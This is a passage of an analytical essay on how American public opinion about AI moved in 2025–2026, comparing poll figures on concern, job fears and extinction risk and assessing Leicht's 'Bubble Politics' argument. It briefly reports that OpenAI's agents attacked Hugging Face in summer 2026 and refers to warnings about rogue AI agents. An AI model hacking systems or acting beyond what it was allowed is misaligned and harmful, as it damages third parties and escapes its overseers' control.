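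Other pollsters repeated broader questions about AI. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and its latest results come from 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026). In March 2026, Quinnipiac repeated several questions from *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, its poll published in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025, 2026). The 2026 sample was 1,397 adults, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI after two years of becoming more positive, and Semafor reported the figures.

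| Pollster | Answer | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 50% (9–15 June 2025) | 52% (22–28 June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Bentley-Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (2026) |

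Concern did not fall on any of these questions, though none of them is about catastrophe. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose sharply well before GPT-5, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. It has stayed within two points of 52% since.

### How much the columns could have moved

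The polls don't rule out a brief dip in the autumn of 2025. The closest in time is YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 adults from 14 to 16 August, a week after the launch. In it, 16% named robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. There is no earlier result to compare this with, so it can't show a fall. Republicans chose AI a little more often than Democrats (18% to 12%), but 56% of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

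The same survey suggests why any dip would have been small. A third of adults said they never used AI for personal purposes, so the difference between o3 and GPT-5 can't have meant much to them. Even if one adult in 20 read any of the sceptical columns, and one in five of those readers stopped being concerned, national concern would fall by only one point, which a poll of 1,100 people couldn't detect. The columns could matter only by persuading a few influential readers, and the most influential reader on AI policy had posted his opinion before they appeared.

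Android Central (2025) reported that most Americans expected AI to destroy humanity one day, citing a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults conducted for Yahoo from 23 to 27 October. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Some respondents must have held both views. The two can be reconciled, since AI could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people, but many respondents had probably not thought about it for long.

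Later events explain the change in opinion in 2026 better than the columns do, but they don't explain all of it. The share of people in Quinnipiac's polls who expected AI to do more harm than good had stopped rising by March, before the government became alarmed about Mythos and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer. In September it was 53%, about the same as in March. General dislike of AI had grown for other reasons, and worry about jobs is an obvious possible cause.

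Fear of extinction may have risen later. In March 2026, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were. Anyone who said yes to the question about AI should also say yes to this one, so fear of AI had probably not surged by then. This is only a hint, because people don't always answer differently worded questions consistently. The sharp rise among liberals was visible in September, after the hacking and after several Anthropic employees had publicly warned that AI might kill billions.

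### The 73% of September 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The pollsters linked the survey to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. The combined 73% can't be compared with YouGov's 43% from June 2025, because it is much easier to agree that something could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

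Other polls that month used different wording and found similar results. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a figure ten points lower, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported on a Politico poll.

Most voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction did not treat it as a top political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. It found that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still ranked other issues higher, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. A politician reading this would see little reason to centre a campaign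 on AI catastrophe.

### Leicht's warning about excitement

In "Bubble Politics", Leicht argued that AI policy was "dramatically overexposed" to a change of mood. In his account, government support keeps investors confident because AI companies need permits, power and lenient rules. If the mood turned, officials would stop boasting about data centres, investors would grow nervous, and falling share prices would convince more officials that AI had been hype.

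He expected three consequences besides damage to the reputations of people who had predicted fast progress. Policies to promote AI would lose credibility. So would rules against catastrophic risks, because they depend on belief in rapid progress. And populist attacks on AI would become more attractive, since nobody would have to take experts' warnings about its power seriously. He thought safety policy was especially fragile because the right disliked regulation and the left didn't believe Silicon Valley's claims about what was coming.

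The crash he was preparing for had not happened by December 2026, so most of this remains untested. There was a small test in August 2025, when officials asked whether GPT-5 was a flop and policy went on as before. The Mythos episode supports his diagnosis better, because policy did swing with news about a single model, though towards caution.

The part about a political home has proved less accurate. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally afraid of extinction. The left seems to have accepted that AI is powerful without coming to like the companies that make it. Populist opposition also began without a crash. Platformer was already describing a public backlash against data centres in the spring.

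Public support for safety rules also rests on distrust of the AI industry, which is more durable than excitement about AI. In February, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Americans had little trust in AI and thought companies were investing too much in it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In the same poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. People who already distrust the industry and think it is overspending would be unlikely to want fewer rules after a crash.

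Leicht's warning applies better to officials. The Trump administration had worried about powerful models for only a few months, mainly because of hacking, and its voters were less alarmed than the rest of the country. A crash could still give the administration a reason to drop the subject.
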